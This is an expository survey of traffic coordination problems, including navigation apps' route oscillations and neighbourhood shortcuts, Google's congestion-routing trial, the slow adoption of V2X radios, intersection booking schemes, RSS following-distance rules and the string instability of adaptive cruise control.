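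They prove that traffic on the two roads always settles into the same steady pattern, however it starts. The queue on the access road may still grow without end. With 2,100 cars an hour and drivers who follow the app closely, this happens once about 15 per cent of drivers use it, because more than 900 an hour then try to take the short road. The short road's travel time stops rising at 7.05 minutes, since no more cars can get in, and it still looks quicker than the long road. By the time 42 per cent use the app, about 1,285 cars an hour are trying to take the short road and 385 of them join the queue, while the long road has room for nearly 1,000 more.

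This result depends on an odd assumption in the model, that the app compares travel times on the two roads but ignores the wait to enter them. An app that included the wait for the short road would send people to the long one. If drivers follow the advice loosely, the queue appears only when nearly all of them have the app. Toso and colleagues also ran 15-minute simulations in Aimsun, a commercial program that models each car separately. The short road filled up and the access road became more crowded, but the crowding there levelled off instead of growing for ever.

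### Old reports and swinging crowds

The proof that traffic settles down also assumes that drivers react to current travel times. In practice, travel time reports take time to collect, and drivers take time to reach the road.

Suppose 100 drivers leave every half hour and choose between two identical roads, north and south. Each road takes 10 minutes, plus 1 minute for every 10 cars in the group that take it. The drivers all follow an app that recommends whichever road was quicker for the previous group, so its information is half an hour old.

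| Departure | Cars, north | Cars, south | Minutes, north | Minutes, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 60 | 40 | 16 | 14 |
| 8:30 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 9:00 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 9:30 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 20 |

An even split would give everyone a 15-minute trip. Instead, a small imbalance at 8:00 starts an endless swing between the roads, and every driver after 8:00 needs 20 minutes. If the reports were an hour old, two groups in a row would take the same road before drivers switched. On a real road, the second group would also join the back of the first group's queue.

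The loss is small while few people use the app. If a share s of the drivers use it and the others divide evenly, the average trip takes 15 + 5s² minutes, or 15.2 minutes when s is 20 per cent. The app's users take 15 + 5s minutes, or 16 in this case, because they are always on the more crowded road, while the others average 15. Users therefore have a reason to stop following the app, and the swing would weaken if they did.

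*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a swing of this kind among AI agents that repeatedly chose between two roads. While the agents received an advisory that included a warning, most of them stayed on one road. After round 30, the experimenters replaced the advisory with numerical reports. In the next round, between 96 and 100 per cent of the agents took the road that had been almost empty, and the average trip took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips in rounds 36 to 50 averaged 67 to 74 minutes. People given the same warning took the less-crowded road, so the agents' near-unanimity may not carry over to human drivers.

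Another laboratory experiment, *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, also found that the harm fades. Giving all users past congestion data made outcomes worse at first, but after users adjusted, outcomes were more efficient than with no information, whether some or all of them had the data. Both results suggest that a crowd can learn to reduce its own swings when the situation repeats, though drivers have much less chance to learn when the cause is a one-off event such as an accident.

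### Several providers, each with part of the picture

A single provider serving all 100 drivers could stop the swing by sending 50 each way. Two providers, Red and Blue, with 50 users each would each control only half of the traffic. Suppose Red splits its users evenly between the roads and Blue sends all of its users to the road that was quicker last time. That road gets 75 cars and takes 17.5 minutes, while the other gets 25 and takes 12.5. Red's users average 15 minutes, and Blue's all take 17.5.

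Blue would therefore help its own users by dividing them too, and then neither provider could do better by changing alone. The swing in this example is a failure of coordination, because neither company has to sacrifice anything to end it. But Red cannot tell how many cars Blue is about to send, and Blue stops getting phone data from any road its users have left. If all of Blue's users go south, Blue has to estimate traffic on the north road from past averages or other data.

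Jane Macfarlane of the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point about real apps in an interview with *The National*, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. She said each provider receives data only from its own users' devices, which clouds its "understanding of reality". Her institute called for companies and governments to pool their traffic data. Waze, which Google owns, already exchanged data with more than 100 cities, but Google and Apple were unwilling to share theirs with cities or with each other. In the Route Fifty article, first published in *The Atlantic*, Alexandre Bayen, also at Berkeley, suggests that apps should deliberately spread drivers over different routes, which would require the companies to collaborate.

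Competition between navigation services does not by itself spread traffic if they recommend much the same roads. For *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues requested routes in Florence, Milan and Rome from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. On average, the routes from different services overlapped by about 76 per cent. The researchers also simulated drivers using a mixture of services, and the results were similar to those for a single service.

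### Shortcuts through residential streets

Apps can also harm people who are not driving. When a main road slows down, a residential street beside it may become a minute quicker. The app sends drivers down that street to save the minute, without accounting for the noise, the danger to children or the trouble residents have getting out of their driveways. More cars follow until the street is as slow as the main road. The shortcut then no longer saves drivers any time, but residents still have to live with the extra traffic.

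Shortcuts can slow the main road too. Bayen's team simulated an accident on a freeway, first with no drivers using apps and then with 20 per cent using them. In the second case, drivers leaving the freeway filled the exit ramps, and the queues backed up onto the freeway. Route Fifty reports that traffic on local roads clearly gets worse, but Bayen said that nobody had worked out whether apps help or harm a whole region.

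His team found dozens of press reports of complaints from residents around California. According to RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a critical piece on a conservative opinion site, drivers following apps turned Baxter Street, a steep, narrow street in Los Angeles, into a commuter route, and the city eventually made it one-way. The National quotes a former traffic coordinator for New York City as admitting that "Waze hit transportation planners so fast that we didn't know what to do."

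Other local governments closed roads or lowered speed limits. These measures work because navigation apps stop recommending streets that are closed or slower. They also inconvenience the residents they protect, and the displaced cars may take the next street instead.

California's legislature has passed a bill, AB 2015, that would require the state's transport authorities to study how navigation apps affect freeways and local roads, including safety and emergency response. The study would be due by the start of 2028. As of 11 September 2026, the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (*Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵*, 2026).

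### Three Italian cities in simulation

Cornacchia and colleagues found the opposite shift, from small streets to large ones. They based the trips on GPS records of private cars and simulated the morning peak in SUMO, an open-source traffic program. Across runs, they varied the share of cars following a navigation service's routes from 0 to 100 per cent. The other cars took imperfect versions of the quickest route.

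When every driver followed a navigation service, the cars used 12 to 14 per cent fewer roads in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent fewer in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent fewer in Rome. Much of the traffic moved to highways and main roads. In Milan, these roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 10 to 26 per cent.

Total emissions in heavy traffic usually fell at first as more drivers used a navigation service, but the effect of further use varied by city. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when all drivers used the service. In Florence, the benefit was greatest when 70 to 80 per cent of drivers used a service. In Rome, it peaked earlier for most services, at 20 per cent of drivers for Bing Maps and 40 per cent for Google Maps. With heavier use, emissions rose above the level without any service, by 9.1 per cent for Bing Maps and 2.2 per cent for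 Google Maps. TomTom's fuel-saving routes followed a similar pattern, since a route that saves fuel for one car may not save fuel when every driver takes it.

Two features of the simulation help explain why it showed no rush into side streets. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic, whereas they tend to suggest shortcuts when live data show an accident. The program also imitated drivers without an app by multiplying the expected time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5, which could scatter cars over streets that few real drivers would choose. Route Fifty reports that before mobile apps most people kept to freeways and main roads. If so, the simulation exaggerates both the shift to large roads and the benefit of the first few app users.

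Cornacchia and colleagues think their results probably understate the real impact, because apps and drivers also adapt to each other over time. But that adaptation could either increase or reduce the impact. Live data would steer some cars off a main road once it jammed, which these simulated services could not do, but it could also start the swings described above.

### What the providers claim

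Google also relies largely on simulation to show its app's benefits. In a study of Salt Lake City that Cornacchia and colleagues cite, the company estimated that its routing cut travel time by 6.5 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 per cent. In *Driving a Sustainable Future* (2025), Google also promises Brazilian cities savings in fuel, time and carbon. Waze has described its aim as to "spread cars out across the grid and to alleviate traffic". Macfarlane doubts that these two aims are compatible, because an algorithm that spread cars out as far as possible would cover every street with them.

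Navigation apps plausibly save drivers time, particularly after an accident, when drivers' habits are least useful. This is hard to test on real roads because no city can switch off every app for a month and compare travel times.

### Google's ten-city trial

It is easier to test the narrower question of whether an app can reduce congestion by taking into account some of the delay its users cause. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month trial by Google in ten large US cities. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 stretches of road that regularly jammed and added a penalty for using them to the program that picks routes. The program then sent trips that would have used those stretches along another route if one existed with a similar travel time and similar roads. The penalty works like the toll in the previous section, except that drivers are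 not charged.

The researchers used the modified program across a whole city on some days and the ordinary one on others. Comparing days captures the time saved by everyone who stays on the main road when another driver takes a detour. A comparison of individual drivers on the same day would have missed this gain, which is most of the benefit. The study is therefore the best causal evidence available on routing that accounts for effects on other drivers.

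The program changed the recommended route for under 2 per cent of trips. According to unwire.hk, the alternatives took on average about 30 seconds longer than the quickest route. Speeds on the chosen stretches rose by about 2 per cent in the median case, and by 4.6 per cent in Los Angeles. Across all the roads affected, including those that received the extra cars, speeds still rose by about 0.35 per cent, or 0.5 per cent at peak hours.

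Individual drivers saved very little time. RedState reports an average saving of 0.25 per cent of a trip and unwire.hk reports 0.7 per cent, or about 5 to 13 seconds on a half-hour drive.

RedState also objects that nobody told the drivers, that all the authors work or have worked for Google Research, and that outsiders cannot inspect the trip data. The last objection matters most for the evidence because other researchers cannot repeat the analysis. *Nature Cities* did have the paper reviewed, and Google released its statistical code. Google would not say whether local authorities knew about the trial, according to iPhoned's Dutch report *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien*.

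The results do not show that a permanent or larger scheme would do better. Because the days alternated, commuters had little chance to change their habits. If a main road stayed faster, people who now avoid it would start using it, and some who now take the train would drive. Bayen, a co-author, said the team kept the changes marginal for this reason, according to unwire.hk. iPhoned adds that if too many drivers leave a busy road, it becomes the quickest again and they return.

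Simulations suggest there is more to gain. Çolak, Lima and González found in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* that central routing saves significant time even if it gives only moderate weight to the social good. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports a study in which routes close to the social optimum cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 per cent, or one to three minutes per driver. Those figures assume that drivers follow the program's routes, but an app's users can ignore its advice.

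Drivers can also change apps. Arora and Kreidieh see it as an advantage that the trial benefited all road users, including people who do not use Google Maps. For a company competing for users, this is also a drawback, because a rival that always recommended the quickest route would give its users the emptier main road without the detours.

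## Attempts to let cars of different makes talk to each other, 1999 to 2026

Navigation apps affect one another's users only through their effect on traffic. Cars could also exchange radio messages directly with each other and with roadside equipment such as traffic lights. Engineers have worked on this for decades under the name V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything". The United States set aside radio frequencies for V2X in 1999, but very few cars anywhere can send such messages today.

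### What a message contains

A car with V2X keeps broadcasting a short report about itself. The version that American regulators had in mind, the basic safety message, gives the car's speed, its heading and whether it is braking, according to a 2023 notice in the Federal Register. *V2X explained*, an article by Shivam in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, also includes position and intent. Software in nearby cars can then work out whether two paths will cross, and warn the driver or brake.

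Cameras and radar already measure where other cars are, but they need a clear line of sight. Radio signals can get round corners and work in fog and darkness. Suppose two cars approach a right-angled crossing at 14 metres a second (50 km/h), and a building hides them from each other until each is 15 metres from the crossing. Their cameras give about one second's notice. Radios with a range of 100 metres would connect them when each is about 71 metres away, which gives about five seconds.

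Later designs let cars share more than their current speed and position. Light Reading's *Cellular V2X inches forward as Europe risks being left behind* describes "Day 2" messages, in which a car passes on what its own sensors have detected. Engineers have also designed manoeuvre coordination messages, which let cars announce and agree on their next moves. The two taxis stuck in a narrow street would gain almost nothing from exchanging positions, because each can already detect the other. A message saying "I am about to reverse" could free them, if both makers had agreed on its meaning.

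### Why the first buyer gets nothing

A radar is useful to the first person who buys one, but a V2X radio can warn its owner about another car only if that car has a radio too. If a share p of cars have radios, a new buyer's radio works in a share p of that buyer's encounters, but only p² of encounters between random cars involve two cars with radios. Suppose a law required radios in all new cars, and owners replaced a fifteenth of the fleet each year. After three years, a fifth of cars would have a radio, but both cars would have one in only 4 per cent of encounters. After ten years, the figures would be 67 and 44 per cent.

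Without a law requiring car-to-car radios, adoption may never start. Suppose, using invented figures, that a radio costs $200 and would save its owner $600 in accidents if every other car had one. If the savings are proportional to the share of cars with radios, a radio pays for itself only once a third of cars have one. "Nobody buys" and "everybody buys" are both Nash equilibria, although everyone is $400 better off in the second. Each radio also protects the people in other cars, and this externality makes private demand too low even above the threshold.

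Two incompatible technologies make matters worse. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) builds on Wi-Fi, and cellular V2X (C-V2X) builds on mobile phone standards, although it can also send messages directly between cars without a phone mast. Each needs its own hardware, and the choice between them is a matter of convention, like driving on the left or the right. An article by the market research firm IDTechEx, reposted on SoylentNews a few years ago, roughly estimates that there are about a million V2X cars worldwide, split roughly evenly between the two. The world has well over a billion vehicles, so even if that estimate is far off, the first buyer would have almost no other cars to communicate with. If every car had a radio and half used each system, two cars that met at random could communicate only half the time.

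### How the United States reserved a band and took most of it back

In 1999, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, reserved the 75 megahertz of spectrum between 5.850 and 5.925 gigahertz for intelligent transport. The planned technology was dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). Carmakers were allowed, but not required, to use the band.

In January 2017 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed to require car-to-car messaging in all new light vehicles. The proposal was based on DSRC, but makers could use another technology if it could exchange messages with DSRC radios. NHTSA received 492 comments. Most of the organisations supported a mandate, while most of the individuals worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves.

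In 2020, before NHTSA reached a decision, the FCC gave the lower 45 megahertz of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, and kept 30 megahertz for transport on condition that users switched to C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) gives three reasons: the planned DSRC services had not materialised in 20 years, other technology could provide many of the same safety features, and faster Wi-Fi would benefit the public. The commission put the expected benefits at $17.2 billion. Two transport associations sued to recover the lower part of the band and lost in 2022.

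NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023, citing the FCC's new rules and the arrival of C-V2X, though it said the technology held "tremendous promise" for safety. Carmakers had little reason to install radios that no rule required. The FCC cited the lack of radios when it took the spectrum away, and NHTSA then cited the lost spectrum when it dropped the rule that would have required the radios.

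The FCC completed the change in November 2024 with technical rules for C-V2X. DSRC licences must end by 14 December 2026 (FCC, 2024). Owners of DSRC equipment get no compensation. Utah's transport department, an early DSRC user, had told the commission that it could not switch off the units in its vehicles remotely, so it planned to swap them at night.

The smaller band may be too narrow for the messages that would help most with coordination. The Institute of Transportation Engineers told the FCC that 30 megahertz would probably rule out coordinating manoeuvres and sharing sensor data. Carmakers asked for 40 megahertz more. Opponents suspected the carmakers wanted it for commercial services. The FCC answered that 30 megahertz was enough for basic safety and that the industry should test the limits of that band first. Neither side has much evidence from real traffic, because few cars have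 the equipment.

With no federal mandate, American deployment in 2026 has concentrated on roadside equipment. MarketsandMarkets' *V2X Market worth $4.05 billion by 2035* (2026), a market research firm's press release, reports that government-backed sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah had passed two of three readiness demonstrations. OmniTrust (2026), which sells security software for such systems, announced a scheme covering 750 intersections around Phoenix. The scheme will at first give authorised vehicles priority at traffic lights and send warnings to drivers and road workers. Kapsch TrafficCom's *V2X Tolling Technology Moves from Pilot to Production* (2025) describes using the same radio to pay road tolls, partly to encourage people to adopt it.

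These uses avoid the first buyer's problem, since a driver benefits from a connected traffic light even if no other car has a radio. They could gradually increase the number of cars that can also talk to each other. However, all three announcements come from companies with a commercial interest, and the 750 intersections are only planned.

### Europe, China and India

Europe let both technologies use the band. Shivam calls the European approach fragmented, with most installations using DSRC. Light Reading says that DSRC lasted so long there mainly because Volkswagen supported it, and that a consensus has since formed around 5G. By allowing both, regulators avoided choosing the wrong technology, but they left carmakers, who all needed to use the same one, to agree on it themselves.

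China backed C-V2X and dropped DSRC. According to SoylentNews, it also added V2X to its new-car safety ratings from 2024. This gives a maker that wants five stars a reason to install the radio whatever other makers do, whereas the radio's value to a buyer depends on the chance of meeting another equipped car.

India may go furthest. MarketsandMarkets reports that draft rules there would require car-to-car radios from October 2028 in vehicle classes ranging from mopeds to trucks. 5GAA (2026), an association of carmakers and telecoms companies that promotes C-V2X, says the technical standard still needs work on testing, security and compatibility between makes.

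### Booking a slot at a junction

These messages are all warnings, which each car responds to independently. Messages could also allocate road space among cars in advance. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) proposed replacing traffic lights with a system for driverless cars to book passage through an intersection, which they compared to reserving a hotel room.

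As a car approaches, it sends the junction's computer a request containing its arrival time, speed, size, direction and ability to accelerate and brake. The computer divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them, adding a safety margin around the car. It first tries a path at maximum acceleration, then one at constant speed. A path fails if another car has already booked any of its tiles for the same moment. If either path is free, the computer books the tiles and sends the car its instructions. Otherwise, it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another. No car may enter without a booking, so a lost message can delay a car but cannot cause a crash.

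For example, suppose a northbound car has booked the centre tile from 12.0 to 12.6 seconds past the minute, and an eastbound car requests it for 12.4. The computer rejects the request, so the eastbound car slows down, requests 12.9 and gets it. It loses half a second, whereas a traffic light might have stopped it for twenty seconds.

Dresner and Stone tested the system in their own simulator. With one lane in each direction and more traffic than any of their simulated traffic lights could handle, the system delayed the average car by less than a tenth of a second, using a grid of only four tiles. With three lanes each way, turning traffic and a grid of 24 by 24 tiles, the average delay in heavy traffic rose to 0.35 seconds, almost as low as at an imaginary junction where cars could drive through one another.

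The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage. The traffic lights ran on fixed cycles of 10 to 50 seconds regardless of traffic, and there were no pedestrians. Human drivers also take away most of the benefit. Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for them and let driverless cars cross on red with a booking. When half of the drivers were human, driverless cars saved only a little time. The large savings came when fewer than a tenth were human and the lights could turn green for one lane at a time. In light traffic, the few remaining human drivers then waited longer than they would at an ordinary light. A city that installed the system early would therefore pay the full cost for a small part of the gain, like the first buyer of a V2X radio.

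VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, accept that equipping an intersection with a central computer is expensive, and propose a version without one, in which cars negotiate directly with each other. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* claims that this version keeps many of the benefits of the central computer in light or moderate traffic.

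### What happens when a car lies or ignores the answer

The junction's computer has to rely on the information that cars send. Dresner and Stone argue that a car would gain nothing by sending a false arrival time or speed, because it cannot use a slot that it fails to reach on time. But a car would gain by falsely identifying itself as an ambulance, since the system gives priority to lanes with an approaching ambulance. In the simulation, this takes only a single marker in the car's request. Dresner and Stone leave the necessary safeguards, such as secret keys, to specialists in computer security.

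A maker can also gain an advantage without lying. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) points out that when two cars want the same tiles, the one that asks first gets them. Software that asks earlier may therefore win more slots. Matteo Vasirani and Sascha Ossowski proposed auctioning the slots instead, according to *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024). Drivers in a hurry could then pay to cross sooner, which would remove the advantage of asking early but favor richer drivers.

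The more serious danger is a car that enters without a booking or doesn't keep to the one it has. The system saves time by letting cars miss each other narrowly, so cars inside the junction ignore what would normally look like an imminent collision. To see what a failure would do, Dresner and Stone made one car stop suddenly in the junction during heavy traffic and counted the cars involved in the crash over the next minute.

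| Response of the junction's computer | Cars involved, 3 lanes each way | Cars involved, 6 lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps granting slots | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Stops granting slots | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also broadcasts a warning that every car receives | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The lower rows depend on the computer learning of the crash immediately. When the simulated computer took five seconds to notice, the results were about the same as if no car had received the warning. A broken-down car might report its own collision, but a car that drives in without permission has not yet hit anything and is unlikely to report itself. The computer also cannot cancel bookings it has already granted, because other cars have no incentive to confirm that they have given up their slots.

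Dresner and Stone estimate that the system would cut collisions at junctions by more than 80 per cent. They start from a US government report that attributed over 95 per cent of accidents to drivers, remove all of those, and assume that each remaining accident involves about three cars instead of one. The calculation leaves out faults in the driving software, which they list as a possible cause of collisions, and companies that deviate from the protocol to get their passengers home sooner. The safety estimate therefore deserves much less weight than the delay figures, which are a good guide to what full cooperation could achieve.

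### Safe driving rules that need no messages

In another approach, every car follows the same rules and relies on its own sensors. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked for Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance systems. They wanted a minimum standard that outsiders could check and that would apply to every self-driving car.

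The basic rule sets the gap behind another car. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and that the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is the difference between their stopping distances:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, ρ is the reaction time, a is the hardest acceleration during that time, b is the guaranteed minimum braking of the car behind, and B is the hardest braking expected of the car in front. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

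If two cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s², the hardest braking assumed, it stops in 25 metres. The car behind is assumed to accelerate at 2 m/s² during its half-second reaction time, so it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres a second before it brakes. At the guaranteed braking rate of 4 m/s², it then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres.

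*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a program that verifies mathematical proofs to check the rules for cars travelling in line. The proof covers only movement along the road, and it shows that cars obeying the rules cannot collide if its assumptions hold. A car in front that brakes harder than assumed can still cause a crash. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 deals with such assumptions about other road users.

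Makers have some freedom in choosing the numbers and an incentive to choose optimistic ones. If a company assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap falls from 40 metres to 32. Its cars then fit more easily into heavy traffic, while more cautious makers' cars keep having to drop back when other vehicles cut in. Messages between vehicles could shorten the gap more safely. If a truck accurately reported that it could brake at no more than 5 m/s², the car behind it would need a gap of only 25 metres.

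### Who goes first

Such rules determine which car must brake. On an open road, for example, the car behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into formal logic, describes it as an obligation not to drive aggressively and permission to drive assertively. The line between the two depends on what a society accepts, so a merge considered safe in one city may be considered rude in another. RSS is meant to prevent all accidents if every car meets the obligation.

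Permission to go does not determine which car goes first. If two driverless cars from different companies meet at a one-lane bridge where neither has priority, they can get stuck like the two taxis in the narrow street, and neither breaks a safety rule by waiting. If both set off, the rules only require them to stop before they collide.

Dresner and Stone list avoiding collisions and getting every car across the junction as separate requirements. An early version of their booking system met only the first. Cars could not accelerate inside the junction, so one slow crossing held up the next car, which crossed even more slowly, until heavy traffic came to a standstill.

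The two cars at the bridge need a shared rule for breaking the tie, such as letting the northbound car cross first. Such a rule could work without radio, since each car can detect which way it is facing, but both companies would have to program the same rule. A radio message could also break the tie, but only if the companies had agreed which car must give way when both send a message that they are going.

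## Cruise control systems following one another, 2008 to 2026

Unlike the two cars at the bridge, cars in a single lane don't have to settle who goes first, because each follows the one in front. They still affect each other through the gaps between them, and a slight change of speed at the front can force a car far behind to stop.

### Jams without a cause

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and other Japanese researchers had drivers follow each other round an unobstructed circular track. The cars started evenly spaced and at the same speed, but small differences in speed grew until a jam formed and moved backwards round the track, as fast as jams move along highways. The press report *An accident?* (2008) attributes such jams simply to too many cars on the road.

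The ring experiment showed that a jam can form on a crowded road without a bottleneck. Some traffic engineers had argued that a bottleneck causes every jam, and that people who saw none had not looked far enough. On a real highway, a bottleneck may still set off the jam.

Whether a disturbance grows depends on how each driver responds to the car in front. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a speed change shrinks as it passes backwards. If each car instead enlarges a dip in speed by 20 per cent, a dip of 1 km/h at the front grows to about 6 km/h after ten cars and 38 km/h after twenty. In a line travelling at 50 km/h, the 22nd car behind the leader would have to stop. If each car shrank the dip by 20 per cent, about a tenth of it would remain after ten cars.

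### How cruise control chooses its speed

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the gap to the car in front and that car's speed, then accelerates or brakes to keep the distance the driver has selected. Researchers once expected it to prevent traffic jams. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2001 claim by Treiber and Helbing that driver-assistance systems in a fifth of vehicles could eliminate almost all congestion.

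Little is public about how makers' systems actually work, according to *openACC* (2020), which introduces an open database of car-following tests. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, therefore approximated them with an equation:

acceleration = k₁(s − s₀ − hv) + k₂(w − v)

Here s is the gap, s₀ is the gap the car would leave at a standstill, v is its own speed and w is the speed of the car in front. The time gap h, in seconds, depends on the driver's setting. The first term moves the car towards its target gap, s₀ + hv, and the second matches its speed to that of the car in front. k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly the car reacts. Its readings of s and w arrive after a delay, τ.

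One of the cars they tested, at its shortest setting, had h = 0.82 seconds, s₀ = 8 metres, k₂ = 0.34 and τ = 0.95 seconds. At 22.4 metres a second (50 mph), it aims for a gap of 26.4 metres. Suppose the car in front suddenly slows by 2.7 metres a second (6 mph). For almost a second the follower does nothing. It then brakes at 0.9 m/s², and more gently as the speeds converge. If it did no more than match speeds, the gap would shrink by

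2.7 × (τ + 1/k₂) = 2.7 × 3.9 = 10.5 metres

At the lower speed, however, the target gap is only 2.2 metres shorter. The car would end up about 8 metres too close, so it has to drive more slowly than the car in front until the gap reopens. The next car back then faces a larger drop in speed than this one did.

To avoid this, the time gap h has to be at least roughly τ + 1/k₂. A car that responds slowly or brakes gently needs a longer gap, which a short setting doesn't provide. This car would need nearly 4 seconds, or about 3.5 if the calculation includes k₁.

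### Tests of commercial systems

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two makers, whose names they withheld. Each car followed a lead car through a series of speed changes, and the researchers used the recordings to estimate the equation's parameters. They classed all seven as string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap settings.

The researchers then put seven cars of one model in a line behind a research vehicle, which slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front of it. The last fell below 25 mph, the minimum for its cruise control, and the driver had to take over. The 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph over seven cars, or by about 23 per cent per car. The fitted equation had predicted that the last car would stay above 30 mph, so the equations may understate the problem in the other models too.

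All seven followers ran the same software, so a mismatch between rival makers cannot explain the result. Lines of mixed makes have also been unstable. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a 2019 test in which Knoop and others drove seven cars of four makes in a line for almost 500 km on public roads. The line became unstable when all the cars used ACC, and the speed swings created a risk of rear-end collisions. Such tests are hard to run because other drivers cut into the line, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025).

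An unstable system does not enlarge every disturbance. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) classed a 2015 luxury electric car as unstable but found that moderately long lines of such cars could still damp some disturbances. A test with only one kind of dip in speed can therefore miss a problem that another kind would expose.

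### Ten cars of seven makes

The broadest test took place in Hungary in October 2019. Ciuffo and colleagues, several of them from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, rented ten cars: three Teslas, two Audis, and one each from Mercedes-Benz, Jaguar, BMW, Toyota and Mazda. The cars followed a lead vehicle in several orders. Some cars dropped out of individual runs when their equipment failed.

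On the first day, the lead vehicle drove round a nearly flat circular track at 30 or 40 km/h, braked to a lower speed and accelerated again. The effect on the vehicles following it depended on the gap setting.

| Gap setting | Size of the dip, from first follower to last | Flow lost after one dip from 40 to 20 km/h, cars an hour | Followers' average extra energy use, compared with the lead vehicle |
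|---|---|---|---|
| Short | More than doubled | 407 | 19 to 37% |
| Medium | Roughly unchanged | 106 | Too few data |
| Long | Almost halved | 4 | −4 to 9% |

The lost flow is the difference between the number of cars passing while the line slows down and the number passing while it speeds up again. Only the short setting matched the flow of human drivers, about 2,000 cars an hour. After a large dip, it lost most of its advantage over the medium setting. The long setting kept traffic smooth but let the fewest cars through.

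On the second day, the cars drove on a track with curves and slopes, where the lead car kept a constant speed. A change from downhill to uphill was enough to start a wave of slowing. In one run at 30 km/h with short gaps, the first follower slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. The long gap setting, which had kept the line stable on the flat track, did not do so here, though the cars towards the back stopped enlarging the drop in speed. Results from the flat track may therefore overstate how well long gaps work on ordinary roads.

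The last cars in the line sometimes came within 4 seconds of a collision at their current speeds, and occasionally within 1.5 seconds. The researchers, who were riding in the cars, doubted that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the lead vehicle had braked harder.

It is less clear whether ACC is worse than human driving, which produced the jam on Sugiyama's ring. On the hilly track, human-driven followers used 11 to 17 per cent more energy than the lead car, compared with 24 to 29 per cent for ACC with short gaps. But the human drivers knew they were being tested, and organisers warned them of hazards by radio. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers, and caution that commercial systems may still enlarge disturbances less than people do. Motoring Research's *Adaptive cruise control could kill the phantom traffic jam* reports closed-course experiments by Ford and Vanderbilt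 University that favoured ACC. Ford sells such systems, so it had an interest in the outcome. The results need not conflict, because a system can improve on human drivers and still be unstable.

### Why makers have little reason to fix it

A car that turns a 1 km/h drop in speed ahead of it into a 1.2 km/h drop barely affects its own passengers, and most of the harm falls on people further back. Gentle braking is comfortable, and a short gap leaves less room for other drivers to cut in. A maker that judges its system by how it feels from inside the car could reasonably choose both, even though together they destabilise the line of cars. This explanation fits the tests, but outsiders cannot confirm it without knowing how makers chose their settings.

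The driver's interests partly overlap with everyone else's. On the hilly track, Ciuffo and colleagues took a line of cars using the short gap setting and switched two in the middle to the long one. Those two used 4 to 18 per cent less energy, and the cars behind them used 8 to 22 per cent less. Drivers would therefore save some energy by choosing a longer gap, but they can't easily notice the saving, and the larger saving goes to the cars behind them.

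Makers also seem able to build systems that damp disturbances better. The Toyota damped them at every setting on both tracks, although Ciuffo and colleagues warn that its position in the line may have helped. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) used data from an earlier test of five commercial cars, whose systems had amplified waves. The researchers kept the lead car's recorded movements but simulated the four followers with programs designed for string stability, and the waves disappeared. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* considers cars that react to several vehicles ahead instead of one, as attentive drivers do. This would not require V2X radios.

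Ciuffo and colleagues want regulators to require string stability. Makers faced almost no legal requirements for ACC because regulators treated it as a comfort feature that the driver supervises. The first UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in 2020, sets minimum gaps for cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 60 km/h. Those gaps are close to what the tested cars already kept, and the regulation does not mention string stability. A requirement would be hard to enforce, since a system that passes on a flat track can still fail on a hill.

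### One steady car

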